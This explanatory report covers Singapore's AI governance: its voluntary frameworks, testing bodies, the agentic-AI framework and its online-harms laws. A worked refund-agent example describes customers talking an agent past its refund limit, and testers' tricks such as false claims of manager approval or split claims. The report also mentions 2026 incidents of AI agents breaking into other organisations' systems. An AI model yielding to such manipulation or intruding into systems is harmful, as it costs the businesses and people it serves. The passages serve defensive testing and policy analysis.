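# Singapore's AI testing and diplomacy, and its possible role in an international AI regime

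## What is Singapore's approach to AI governance?

Singapore's companies and public agencies use AI heavily, but the country has no developer of the world's most capable AI systems. It also has no general AI law. The government instead relies on voluntary frameworks that describe good practice for companies, free software that companies can use to test their own AI products, and international meetings that it hosts for scientists and officials.

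Singapore has chosen not to build frontier AI models, largely because of money. It has a language model, SEA-LION, designed for the languages and cultures of South-east Asia, but according to GovInsider's *In a two-horse AI race, not hitching a ride is the way*, the country concluded that competing with larger states on computing power would be a distraction. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, told AI safety researchers in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026) that Singapore cannot outspend the biggest spenders and may never control the frontier. She wants companies and researchers to come because they trust Singapore, and she treats safety work as part of what it offers them.

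Teo usually explains why Singapore works on the safety of AI systems it does not make by comparing this work with running its airport. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo (2026) said she reminds her counterparts from other governments that Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus. It still has to care how manufacturers build aircraft, how engineers maintain and overhaul them, and how controllers manage air traffic, because otherwise it could not run an air hub and answer for the lives of millions of passengers. She went further in September 2026, writing that thousands of standards and regulations keep air travellers safe and that AI will in time need something similar, according to The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*.

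The aviation comparison explains Singapore's motives convincingly but its powers less well. An aviation authority can examine an aircraft on the ground and refuse it permission to fly, whereas Teo warned in her May 2026 speech that countries may come to rely on AI systems they neither control nor can fully inspect. Some models also pass no checkpoint, because anyone can download an openly available model and run it privately, as she pointed out in remarks that appear in CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*. Anthropic, a leading American developer whose Claude models are closed, signed a cooperation agreement with the government on 14 October 2026. Its head of Asia-Pacific policy said the same day that Singapore does not receive priority access to unreleased models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate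 AI models for safety*.

Lawyers call this approach soft law, meaning guidance, standards and declarations that shape conduct without legal penalties. One example is the starter kit for testing applications that use large language models. *About Artificial Intelligence*, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that writes most of these documents, describes the kit as a set of voluntary guidelines, and companies that ignore it are not fined. Ministers use similar language. When members of parliament asked about safety requirements for AI models on 7 October 2026, Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How replied that the government was reviewing its frameworks, and he "encouraged" private organisations to take care, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*. Some binding laws also apply. Companies that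 feed personal data to an AI system must comply with the data protection statute, and a 2025 law requires online services to remove certain harmful content once someone notifies them of it.

### Who does what

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which Teo heads, has overall charge of AI governance. Its remit, set out in MDDI's *Our purpose*, covers the infocomm technology, cybersecurity and media sectors and the government's own digitalisation. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong chairs a National AI Council, which the government created with its 2026 budget. The council is meant to spread the use of AI in key sectors such as finance, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions* (2026).

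The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) does most of Singapore's work on AI governance. It is a statutory board, a public agency set up by its own statute, and it reports to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). IMDA wrote the Model AI Governance Frameworks, which advise companies on how to deploy AI responsibly, and built AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit. Because it also promotes the digital economy, it both encourages companies to adopt AI and advises them on the risks.

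The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), part of IMDA, was established in 2013 to administer and enforce the Personal Data Protection Act, according to IMDA's *Personal Data Protection*. The PDPC entered AI policy directly with its *Advisory Guidelines on use of Personal Data in AI Recommendation and Decision* (2024), which cover personal data in systems that recommend things to people or make decisions about them.

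The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA. It maintains the testing tools and brings in companies to help develop them. In July 2025 it had nine premier members, including Google, IBM, Microsoft and IMDA itself, and more than 180 general members. It also runs a scheme that accredits private testing firms, and it announced the first five accredited firms in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

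The Singapore AI Safety Institute (AISI) tests AI models and develops better ways of testing them. An existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University took on the role on 22 May 2024 (NTU, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). The centre leads the technical work, while IMDA partners it in that work, develops baseline policy and deals with foreign governments and institutes (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *About Us*). The centre has a $50 million grant dating from October 2022, but the grant also funds research on data sharing and other "trust technologies", so it is not a budget for AI testing alone.

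The Cyber Security Agency defends the country's networks. Its work is relevant to AI governance because, as Teo has said, many AI incidents are fundamentally cyber incidents. Most of its advice to organisations is conventional, such as patching known flaws, using strong authentication and restricting access to important systems.

### The vocabulary of testing

Much of Singapore's AI testing work concerns applications, which are products that companies make with a trained AI model for a particular purpose. For example, the online marketplace Shopee uses Anthropic's model Claude to run customer service chatbots. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA ran a pilot in 2025 in which specialist firms tested products that companies were already using or preparing to use. The pilot involved 16 testers and 17 deployers from 10 industries, according to results published on PR Newswire. One of its main findings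 was that risks depend on the industry, use, culture and language. A general test of the underlying model would miss many of these risks.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, Singapore's institute and its South Korean counterpart tested whether AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take actions on a person's behalf, leak data during routine tasks. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so that testers can compare systems. Singapore worked with Japan's institute on translating local safety benchmarks into several languages, because some failures appear only outside English.

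Red teaming is less structured than benchmark testing. Testers try to make a system misbehave and change their approach as they learn what works. In November and December 2024, IMDA and the organisation Humane Intelligence gathered more than 350 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries to probe four language models, including Claude and SEA-LION, for cultural stereotypes in English and regional languages. Red teaming can find failures that benchmarks miss, but its results are harder to repeat and compare.

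In June 2026, Singapore and Microsoft agreed to explore ways of testing frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level that exists at the time. News coverage used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the example. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, reported worldwide concern that this model could find unknown software vulnerabilities and write the code to exploit them without human help. This is a dangerous capability, meaning one that could seriously help someone cause severe harm or let the system cause it itself. Testing Shopee's chatbot for rude or inaccurate answers would not detect such a capability.

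Singapore has an AI safety institute, a national body that evaluates AI models for safety risks and researches how to evaluate them. Canada, Japan and South Korea have one too. Singapore's institute runs joint tests with other members of an international network of these institutes.

Product assurance and treaty verification are easy to confuse. Product assurance is evidence that a particular product meets stated requirements, usually gathered with the maker's cooperation. Teo gives the example of an IKEA sofa, where the shop tells the buyer that it has survived perhaps 25,000 jumps, so the buyer need not repeat the test at home. Treaty verification means checking whether a state is keeping an agreement, on the assumption that it may try to hide a breach.

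### From the first framework to October 2026

For several years Singapore mainly produced documents and tools. Its diplomacy became much busier in the autumn of 2026, after a run of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. In a speech, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). Prime Minister Wong asked for an independent watchdog that could audit AI systems (Zaidi, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*, 2026). At the end of October he suggested an international pilot for sharing the lessons of serious incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

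Most of the dates below come from official sources or the national press. The exception is the exact day in the January 2026 entry, which comes from a company blog post, *Singapore Releases Advisory Guidelines on Personal Data Protection* (Werner, 2024, updated February 2026). The source for the 2025 meeting is the minister's speech, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (Teo, 2025).

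| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2019 | Singapore releases its first Model AI Governance Framework | IMDA |
| 21 January 2020 | Second edition of the framework | IMDA |
| May 2022 | IMDA releases AI Verify for an international pilot | IMDA |
| 2023 | IMDA makes AI Verify open source | IMDA |
| 1 March 2024 | PDPC publishes guidelines on personal data in AI systems | PDPC |
| 22 May 2024 | The Digital Trust Centre becomes the Singapore AISI | NTU |
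| February 2025 | IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation start the pilot that tests applications | AI Verify Foundation |
| 26 April 2025 | First International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety | Teo |
| 22 January 2026 | IMDA launches a Model Framework for AI agents | Werner |
| 18 May 2026 | Main conference of the second Exchange; Teo describes the plan to accredit private testers | Teo |
| 12 June 2026 | Singapore and Microsoft sign an agreement on testing frontier models | Lee |
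| September 2026 | Singapore proposes a UN framework for AI safeguards | CNA |
| 12 October 2026 | Wong calls for an independent global AI watchdog | Zaidi |
| 14 October 2026 | First five accredited testing firms; starter kit for testing agents | AsiaOne |
| 14 October 2026 | MDDI and Anthropic sign their agreement | The Straits Times |
| 28 October 2026 | Wong proposes an incident-reporting pilot | AsiaOne |

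### Three jobs an international regime might want done

If states agreed on rules for advanced AI and wanted a way to check compliance, Singapore could offer to run tests, accredit testers or host talks. These tasks require different strengths, so a country could be good at one and unsuited to another, but people often group them together as Singapore's "role".

Evaluating a model and reporting the results takes skilled staff, computing power and access to the model. Access is the hardest of these to secure, because the agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic depend on the companies' willingness to cooperate. Singapore's institute has run joint tests with foreign counterparts, mainly on multilingual performance and on agents.

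Singapore now has a working but narrow scheme for accrediting firms that test generative AI applications. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* sets out the conditions. The Foundation checks a firm's technical competence against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit, then its track record, finances and capacity. It also asks the firm to commit to business activity in Singapore. Accreditation lasts 12 months and covers a documented scope of risks. It does not certify that any AI system is safe, and the organisation that buys the test is still responsible for any remaining risk. An international body would have to drop the condition about business activity in Singapore, and would also need testers who could handle frontier models.

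Hosting talks is the least technically demanding role for Singapore. A host needs a venue that rival governments and their scientists will accept, but it does not need access to anyone's model or to judge who is right. The 2025 Exchange brought more than 100 AI scientists and experts to Singapore and produced the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety. This is good evidence that researchers will come, but much weaker evidence that their governments would let a Singaporean laboratory examine a model they regard as a strategic asset.

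IMDA is currently the lead agency for the Singapore AISI, the parent of the AI Verify Foundation and the organiser of the Exchange. This overlap probably does little harm domestically, because the Foundation accredits commercial firms and the AISI is not one. An international regime that wanted Singapore both to test models and to accredit testers would have more reason to object, because the Foundation would be judging competitors or partners of the AISI, which its own parent agency oversees.

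## What do Singapore's voluntary AI frameworks ask of companies?

Singapore has published three AI governance frameworks for companies. The first, published in 2019 and updated in 2020, covers AI that predicts, recommends or classifies. The second, published in 2024, covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The third, published in 2026, covers AI agents.

### The first framework (2019 and 2020)

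PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) was meant to help companies turn ethical principles into working procedures. Governments and international bodies were issuing many such principles at the time, but a company that agreed AI should be fair still had to work out what to change. The PDPC adapted the first edition from a discussion paper of June 2018. Singapore invited companies to try the framework and comment when it was released, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework for public consultation* (2019).

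The second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), kept the same four areas and added industry examples and more detailed advice. It is for companies in any sector that deploy AI at scale, not those whose off-the-shelf software has gained an AI feature. Its two principles are that AI-assisted decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should be human-centric, meaning that people's well-being and safety come first. The PDPC concedes that no company can fully achieve the first.

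Under the first area, internal governance, a bank that uses AI to help process loan applications would decide who is responsible for the system, write procedures for managing the risks and train its staff, as PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020) advises. It would then decide how much human involvement each decision needs, based on how likely and severe the harm to an applicant could be, whether the bank could reverse it, and whether human review is practical. A medical diagnosis, for example, calls for more care than a product recommendation because a mistake could do more harm.

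The third area, operations management, covers the data and the model. The bank would check both for bias and put most effort into the features that affect applicants most, for example by making them easier to explain. Finally, it would decide what to tell applicants and staff about its use of AI, and in how much detail. The PDPC also advises companies to consider doing without AI if using it ethically would cost more than the expected benefit.

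The PDPC's framework does not cover legal liability or the risk of catastrophic failure after a cyberattack on a company that depends heavily on AI. Both omissions matter more now than they did in 2020. The framework also includes very little outside checking. Companies can compare their own practices with it using a self-assessment guide that the PDPC wrote with the World Economic Forum. The PDPC reserves algorithm audits, which examine how an algorithm actually operates, for when a regulator requests one as part of a forensic investigation.

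### Generative AI (2024)

A company that uses generative AI usually builds on a model that another company trained, so it cannot manage all the risks alone. The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, finalised on 30 May 2024, therefore also contains suggestions for model developers and policymakers. It has nine parts, called dimensions.

| Dimension | What it involves in practice |
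|---|---|
| Accountability | Developers and deployers divide responsibility according to how much control each has |
| Data | Developers check the quality of training data and take care over personal and copyrighted material |
| Trusted development and deployment | Developers follow good safety practice and disclose basic facts about the model, rather like a food label |
| Incident reporting | Companies set up ways to receive reports of failures, fix them and notify others |
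| Testing and assurance | Companies bring in outside testers, who work to common standards |
| Security | Companies defend against new attacks, such as malicious instructions in text that a model reads |
| Content provenance | Companies mark AI-generated content, for example with watermarks |
| Safety and alignment research | Governments and laboratories invest in research and share the work |
| AI for public good | Governments widen access to AI and train workers |

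An ordinary company can do little about the last two rows.

### AI agents (2026)

An AI agent can send an email or make a payment, so a mistake can do damage before anyone has read the output. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) deals with this problem and builds on the 2020 framework. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, four months after the first version. It addresses any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds them or buys them, and has four parts:

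1. Assess and bound the risks upfront. The company decides whether the task suits an agent at all, then limits the tools, data and systems that the agent can reach.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable. The company assigns responsibilities to its own teams and its suppliers, and decides which actions need a person's approval.
3. Implement technical controls and processes. The company builds in safeguards, tests the agent before launch, releases it gradually and monitors it afterwards.
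4. Enable end-user responsibility. The company tells users what the agent can do and whom to contact, and trains employees who work with agents so that they keep their own skills.

### A refund agent, step by step

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle complaints and pay refunds. IMDA mentions refund agents only in passing, so this invented example, including its amounts, applies IMDA's general advice.

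The shop would first ask whether it needs an agent. Some refunds follow a simple rule, such as full repayment for a parcel that never left the warehouse, and ordinary software handles these more predictably than an agent would. An agent is better suited to complaints that need judgment, but using one there is risky on most of IMDA's factors. It would handle money and personal data, read text from strangers and issue refunds that are hard to reverse.

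The agent should have only the access its task requires. It could read the order under discussion but not the rest of the customer database. It could use one refund tool, which accepts an order number, an amount and a reason, but it could not change anyone's bank details. IMDA's most useful advice here is to build such limits into the system, not just the agent's instructions. A customer with a cleverly worded message may talk the agent into ignoring an instruction never to refund more than $50, but the message won't work if the payment system rejects any larger refund that lacks a human sign-off. The agent should also have its own identity in the shop's systems, tied to a responsible person or department, and employees should not be able to give it powers they lack.

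For approvals, the shop could copy Dayos, an automation company in Singapore whose IT support agent is one of IMDA's case studies. The agent handles simple, reversible requests on its own, about 60% of the total, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix in another 30% of cases, and the agent does not handle the riskiest 10%. The shop might let its agent pay refunds of up to $50, require staff approval for those up to $500, and leave larger or suspicious claims to people. Even the automatic $50 refunds are debatable, because IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. However, it also gives the example of an agent that needs approval only above a set amount.

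Senior managers would set these limits, the product team would build them, and the security team would try to break them. Customer service staff would decide on individual requests. Because people who see hundreds of requests a day tend to start approving everything, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes and how quickly they decide. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action.

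Before launch, the shop would test entire conversations as well as final replies. It would check that the agent finds the right order, calculates the right amount, follows the refund policy and asks for approval when it should. Testers would also try to cheat the agent, perhaps by claiming that a manager has already agreed, asking about a stranger's order or splitting a large claim into several small ones. They would run each test many times, because an agent can respond differently to the same message. If the shop has another agent that protects revenue, the shop would test the two together, since IMDA warns that one may grant refunds that the other blocks. The starter kit that IMDA released in October 2026 helps companies design such tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*.

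The shop would then release the agent to a small group of customers, log every action and suspend the agent if, say, refunds suddenly jumped. It would tell customers at the start of the chat that they are dealing with an AI agent. It would also tell them which refunds the agent can decide, how the shop uses their data and how to reach a person if they disagree with a decision.

IMDA does not set an amount above which a person must approve a refund, so one shop could choose $50 and another $5,000, and both could claim to follow the framework.

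### What gives the frameworks force

Although the frameworks are voluntary, companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. If the refund agent leaked a customer's address, the data protection statute would apply whether or not the shop had read IMDA's advice. The PDPC says that following the 2020 framework does not excuse a company from any law, but can help it show that it had responsible data practices.

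Sector regulators can add more pressure, especially in finance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in November 2018, before the first framework. It released guidelines on managing AI risk in October 2026, according to The Business Times opinion article *How human should an AI agent seem?*. MAS licenses and inspects banks, so they have reason to take its guidance more seriously than IMDA's. Regulators also work with critical infrastructure operators to decide which safeguards they need, "whether voluntary or not", according to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*.

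Procurement can turn voluntary advice into a contractual duty. IMDA advises companies that buy agents to ask suppliers what the agent can do and how it handles data, and to consider contract provisions on security and performance. Large customers already send suppliers security questionnaires with hundreds of questions. In another of IMDA's case studies, an agent made by the Singapore company Cyber Sierra cut the time a Hong Kong financial institution spent answering them from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Such automation may make a completed questionnaire weaker evidence that anyone at the supplier has thought about the answers.

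The government could use its own money in the same way. IMDA pre-approves digital products that small firms can buy with grants, and it plans to raise the share that use AI from 30% to 50%, according to Conventus Law. Requiring suppliers on that list to follow the frameworks would give companies a commercial reason to adopt them, but Conventus Law lists no such condition. It reports that the government is studying "nutrition labels" for AI applications, which would make it easier for customers to demand safer products.

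### Who follows them

There is little evidence on how many companies follow the frameworks. The PDPC's *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available* (2020) announced a compendium of companies that had implemented the framework or aligned their practices with it, and the then minister welcomed the variety of adopters without giving a number. Version 1.5 of the agentic framework contains 13 case studies from companies and public agencies, besides IMDA's own. These are useful illustrations, but the organisations chose to take part and mostly describe their own work.

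Some of the practices also predate the framework. GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, began cautiously releasing coding agents in October 2025, three months before IMDA published anything on agents. IMDA collected good practice from organisations like this, so their practices cannot show that the framework changed anyone's behaviour. A survey of companies that had no part in writing the framework would be better evidence.

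### The ASEAN guide

Singapore's model has also spread to its neighbours. In February 2024, at a meeting in Singapore, digital ministers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. The guide is voluntary and advises companies on the same four areas as Singapore's 2020 framework, from internal governance to communication with stakeholders. It adds recommendations for governments, such as a regional working group. In 2025 ASEAN extended the guide to generative AI, using the nine dimensions of Singapore's 2024 framework.

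Singapore's influence over the text has not led to a common regional policy, however. Vietnam, an ASEAN member, passed a general AI law in December 2025. Teo has also argued that ASEAN should begin with the dangers that already worry its ministers, such as harmful AI-generated images and cyberattacks, because the ministers may lose interest if the discussion feels too theoretical.

### The argument over voluntary rules

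Teo has made the main case for Singapore's approach. She does not oppose regulation, and expects that safety research will often lead to standards and laws. But she worries that a poorly targeted requirement would slow innovation and give citizens a "false promise" of government protection. She prefers to wait until it is clear what a rule should require and then act fast, as the government did with its 2025 law on harmful online content. Voluntary texts are also easier to revise. IMDA took four months to update its advice on agents, a pace no legislature could easily have matched.

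Teo made a related argument in October 2026, after a member of parliament asked whether frontier developers must promptly report cyber incidents to the authorities. Singapore asks developers for information and access to models where appropriate but does not require access. She said a rigid requirement could lead companies to cooperate less, according to The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S'pore government agencies*. The argument is plausible for frontier developers, which could neglect a small market, but much less convincing for a local shop or bank, which cannot easily leave.

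Singapore's frameworks are voluntary, so a company that ignores them breaks no duty and faces no penalty. Companies can now hire an accredited tester but are not required to. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness across places that have no frontier developer but do influence how companies use AI, a description that fits Singapore. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on general-purpose AI in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. However, only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the European Union legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. These figures describe the whole group, not Singapore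 in particular.

Anton Leicht, a critic whose views Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks that countries like Singapore cannot constrain frontier developers through domestic law and should focus on how companies deploy AI, as Singapore's frameworks mostly do. But his argument is about whom to regulate, so it isn't a reason to keep the rules for deployers voluntary.

Teo's warning about false promises also applies to voluntary rules, because a company can assess itself, announce that it follows the framework and reassure customers who have no way to check. She has acknowledged part of this problem, saying that users cannot reasonably set safety conditions themselves and that policymakers must decide where to make requirements mandatory. Her case for waiting is strong where nobody yet knows how to measure safety, as with the behaviour of many agents working together, but weak for the simpler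 items in the agentic framework. A regulator could already check whether a shop logs its agent's actions, limits payments in the payment system itself and tells customers they are dealing with AI.

The government has moved some way in this direction. In October 2026 Teo said that safeguards should be stronger where the potential harm is greater, and that this could include tighter regulatory oversight and independently verifiable evidence that the safeguards work, The Business Times reported. On 4 November Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, told parliament that Singapore was developing safeguards and standards for AI agents with industry, regulators and international partners, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

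## Why does Singapore legislate on online harms but not on AI as a whole?

Singapore regularly binds technology companies by law. Between 2019 and 2025, Parliament passed five laws on online content that let officials order a platform to act and let a court or regulator fine it for refusing. The government could therefore write an AI law, and its record on online harms helps to explain why it has not.

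### Five laws on online content

The fines below are the most that a company can face, in Singapore dollars.

| Law | In force from | What companies must do | Who gives the order | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA) | 2 October 2019 | Correct, remove or block false statements of fact | Any minister, through the POFMA Office | $500,000 for a company that posts a falsehood; $1 million for a platform, plus $100,000 a day after conviction |
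| Broadcasting Act, as amended in 2022 | February 2023 | Follow online-safety codes; remove the most harmful content | IMDA | $1 million or 10% of Singapore revenue, whichever is higher |
| Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 | February 2024, in stages | Restrict content and accounts linked to listed crimes | Police and other government agencies | $1 million for a large platform that ignores a directive to adopt safeguards |
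| Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024 | In time for the May 2025 election | Take down realistic fakes of candidates | The Returning Officer, who runs the election | $1 million for a social media company |
| Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 | 29 June 2026, in stages | Remove content that harms a particular victim | Commissioner of Online Safety | $500,000, plus $50,000 a day after conviction |

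The *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (POFMA) (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019) lets a minister issue an order when someone has put a false statement of fact online in Singapore, even unknowingly, and the minister believes the order would serve the public interest. Deliberately spreading a falsehood that is likely to damage the public interest is a separate crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, or ten if the offender used a bot or a fake account to spread it faster.

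The Broadcasting Act adds continuing duties for six services, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. They must look for child sexual abuse and terrorist material without waiting for a complaint, and report to IMDA every year, according to The Straits Times' *Measures rolled out in S'pore to keep online users, including teens, safe*. Under the Online Criminal Harms Act, officials usually need reasonable suspicion that an online activity is linked to a listed offence, such as illegal gambling or drug dealing, but the threshold is lower for scams and malicious cyber activity. The police issued new codes of practice under this Act on 17 August 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Issuance Of Codes Of Practice Under The Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026).

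The 2024 election law comes closest to a rule about AI. From the start of an election until the polls close, it bans online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not. It applies equally to AI-generated video and older kinds of editing, and it regulates the advertisement rather than the software used to make it.

### A sexual deepfake, step by step

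Suppose a man uses an AI image generator to make a realistic video of a colleague having sex, and posts it on social media. The 2025 law treats this as intimate image abuse. The Singapore Government Gazette's *Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill* (2025), as introduced that October, gives an almost identical example. If he had pasted her face onto a cartoon, she might still have a complaint of online harassment, but not of intimate image abuse, because the video must be realistic.

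The colleague can go straight to the Online Safety Commission, which opened on 29 June 2026. The Commissioner needs only a reason to suspect abuse, and her report alone can be enough. The Commissioner can order the man to take the video down, the administrator of any group containing it to remove it, and the platform to block it for users in Singapore. Platforms named in regulations may also have to block identical copies. The Bill sets no standard deadline, and each order sets its own.

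If the man ignores the order, he risks a fine of up to $20,000, a year in prison or both. If the platform ignores it, it risks a fine, and the Commissioner can also order internet providers to block the service or app stores to remove its app. The Commissioner can also require the platform to identify an anonymous poster, and may pass the name to the victim so that she can sue, according to the Singapore Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025* (2026).

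She can also send the platform a notice without going through the Commission. The platform must then take reasonable care to assess her complaint and reasonable steps to deal with the video, within a reasonable time or, for platforms named in regulations, within a fixed period. If the video is still online after that, she can sue, and the court will presume that the platform failed in its duty unless the platform proves otherwise. Teo told parliament that platforms had been taking about five days or more to act on valid reports, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Singapore Parliament passes online harms bill*.

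Renae Cheng, a content creator, spent two years dealing with AI-generated TikTok videos in which a stranger kisses and gropes her. TikTok told her that they did not breach its guidelines, and she planned to take the case to the Commission, according to AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified*. Intimate image abuse covers nudity, underwear and sexual acts that people do not ordinarily do in public, so some of her videos might count only as harassment. Victims of harassment must complain to the platform and wait 24 hours before going to the Commission.

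A broader category, "inauthentic material abuse", covers realistic fakes that are likely to cause distress because they are false or misleading. The Commission began with five of the law's 13 categories of harm, which did not include this one. The category was still not in force when influencers found AI copies of themselves selling products, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok ads use AI clones of Dewy Choo and Zhang Linghe*.

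### Why the platform and not the model's maker

The company that made the image generator will normally have no duty at any of these steps, because the Bill covers communicating an intimate image, not generating one. If it also ran the social network, it would have a duty as the network's owner.

Teo explained the reasoning in February 2026. Platforms had always told the government that they were not responsible for generating such images. The government accepted this, but decided that a platform must remove an image once someone has told it about the image.

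This choice makes practical sense because the platform can find and delete the video, whichever software the man used. The maker of the model often can't, especially if he ran an openly available model on his own computer. But the victim gets help only after the video has appeared, and by then other people may have saved it. A model that refused to make sexual images of real people would prevent some of this harm, but Singapore leaves such safeguards largely to voluntary frameworks.

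Parliament has shown that it can regulate toolmakers through POFMA, which makes it a crime to make or alter a bot with the intention of spreading falsehoods in Singapore. An individual can go to prison for up to three years, or six if the falsehood is likely to damage the public interest. But the offence depends on the maker's intention, so a similar rule for AI would apply to someone who built a tool specifically for abuse but rarely to a company selling a general image generator.

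### When Singapore makes a rule binding

Most of these rules share three features. Officials can point to a particular harm, such as a scam advertisement or an intimate image. They can identify an intermediary, usually a platform, that can stop it. And they can order a specific act, such as removing a post, so a court can tell whether the company obeyed.

This pattern is an inference from the statutes, not an official test, and some rules fit it only loosely. The harms covered by POFMA include a loss of public confidence in the government, which is much vaguer than a scam. The government also plans to introduce legislation in early 2027 on social media features for teenagers, and is considering daily time limits and restrictions on autoplay and infinite scroll. These measures would regulate how a product works, to address harm to young people's mental health in general.

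Teo's February remarks fit this pattern. She said that research on AI safety must eventually lead to "operable guardrails", which will very often mean standards, regulations and laws, but that in some areas industry cooperation might be more useful than strict government requirements. She mentioned discussions at Davos about insurance schemes and incentives for model developers, and admitted that there was "no easy landing point just yet". She did not name any requirement that developers should already have to meet.

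### Does frontier AI fit the pattern?

Few companies build frontier models, and their names are public, so they are easier to identify than many of the people who post deepfakes. Most of these companies are abroad, but POFMA and the 2025 law already apply to people and companies outside Singapore. Parliament could let IMDA block an AI service or fine its developer a share of its Singapore revenue. But blocking a popular model might hurt the local banks and shops that use it more than it hurt the developer, and it would not stop people from using an open model they had already downloaded.

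Harm from AI is harder to point to than harm from online content. The Commissioner deals with a video that already exists, whereas the worst risks from frontier models, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, need to be prevented, because ordering a company to remove something afterwards would be little use. Some frontier risks are more concrete, as the 2026 incidents of agents breaking into other organisations' systems showed. The Online Criminal Harms Act covers malicious cyber activity, so it might already allow the government to order a provider to cut off an account that someone is using for an attack.

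The greatest difficulty in regulating AI is deciding what to order. A platform can remove a video in minutes, and anyone can check that it has gone, but if a law told a developer to make its model safe, the developer and the court would have no agreed way to check whether it had. Teo's warning about false promises is most convincing on this point.

But a law on frontier AI need not be so vague. It could require developers to report serious incidents within a set number of days, to hand over the results of their own safety tests, or to tell the government before releasing a model that passes a stated capability threshold. Officials could check the first two fairly easily, though the third would depend on good tests. An incident-reporting duty therefore fits Singapore's pattern quite well. The government's reason for not having one is Teo's fear that developers would cooperate less. That concern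 is mostly about bargaining power, not the difficulty of deciding what to require.

### The civil-liberties criticism of POFMA

Human rights organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the International Commission of Jurists, criticised POFMA before Parliament passed it, mainly because a minister rather than a court first decides what is false.

The details of the statute support much of this criticism. It defines the public interest to include preventing a loss of confidence in the government, so a minister can order a correction to a post that criticises the government. The recipient must ask the same minister to change or cancel the order before appealing to the High Court. The court can set the order aside on only three grounds: the recipient did not post the statement, the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or complying is technically impossible. It cannot set the order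 aside because the minister misjudged the public interest. The order normally stays in force during the appeal.

Ministers' use of the law has added to the concern. They issued the first orders within a single week in late 2019, including one to an opposition politician, according to WILMAP's *Correction Directions Issued to Opposition Politician, Controversial Facebook User, and Facebook* (2019), an entry in a Stanford database. In June 2024 the Ministry of Home Affairs had an order issued to the opposition Singapore Democratic Party over posts on three social media platforms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Investigation regarding published falsehoods by the SDP on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram* (2024). The ministry also used POFMA that year against campaigners who had criticised an execution, according to *POFMA no. 79* (2024) on ifonlysingaporeans, a blog that reposts press reports.

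The government replies that POFMA is mainly a tool for correcting falsehoods, not for censorship. According to the POFMA Office's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act*, a correction order does not require anyone to remove the post, and officials order content to be stopped or blocked only in more serious cases. The law also applies only to statements of fact. In the execution case, the ministry said it was addressing two false statements. The courts have dismissed six challenges in full and allowed one, brought by the Singapore Democratic Party, in part, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed*. We would expect this record if ministers target real falsehoods, but also if the courts have few grounds for disagreeing with them.

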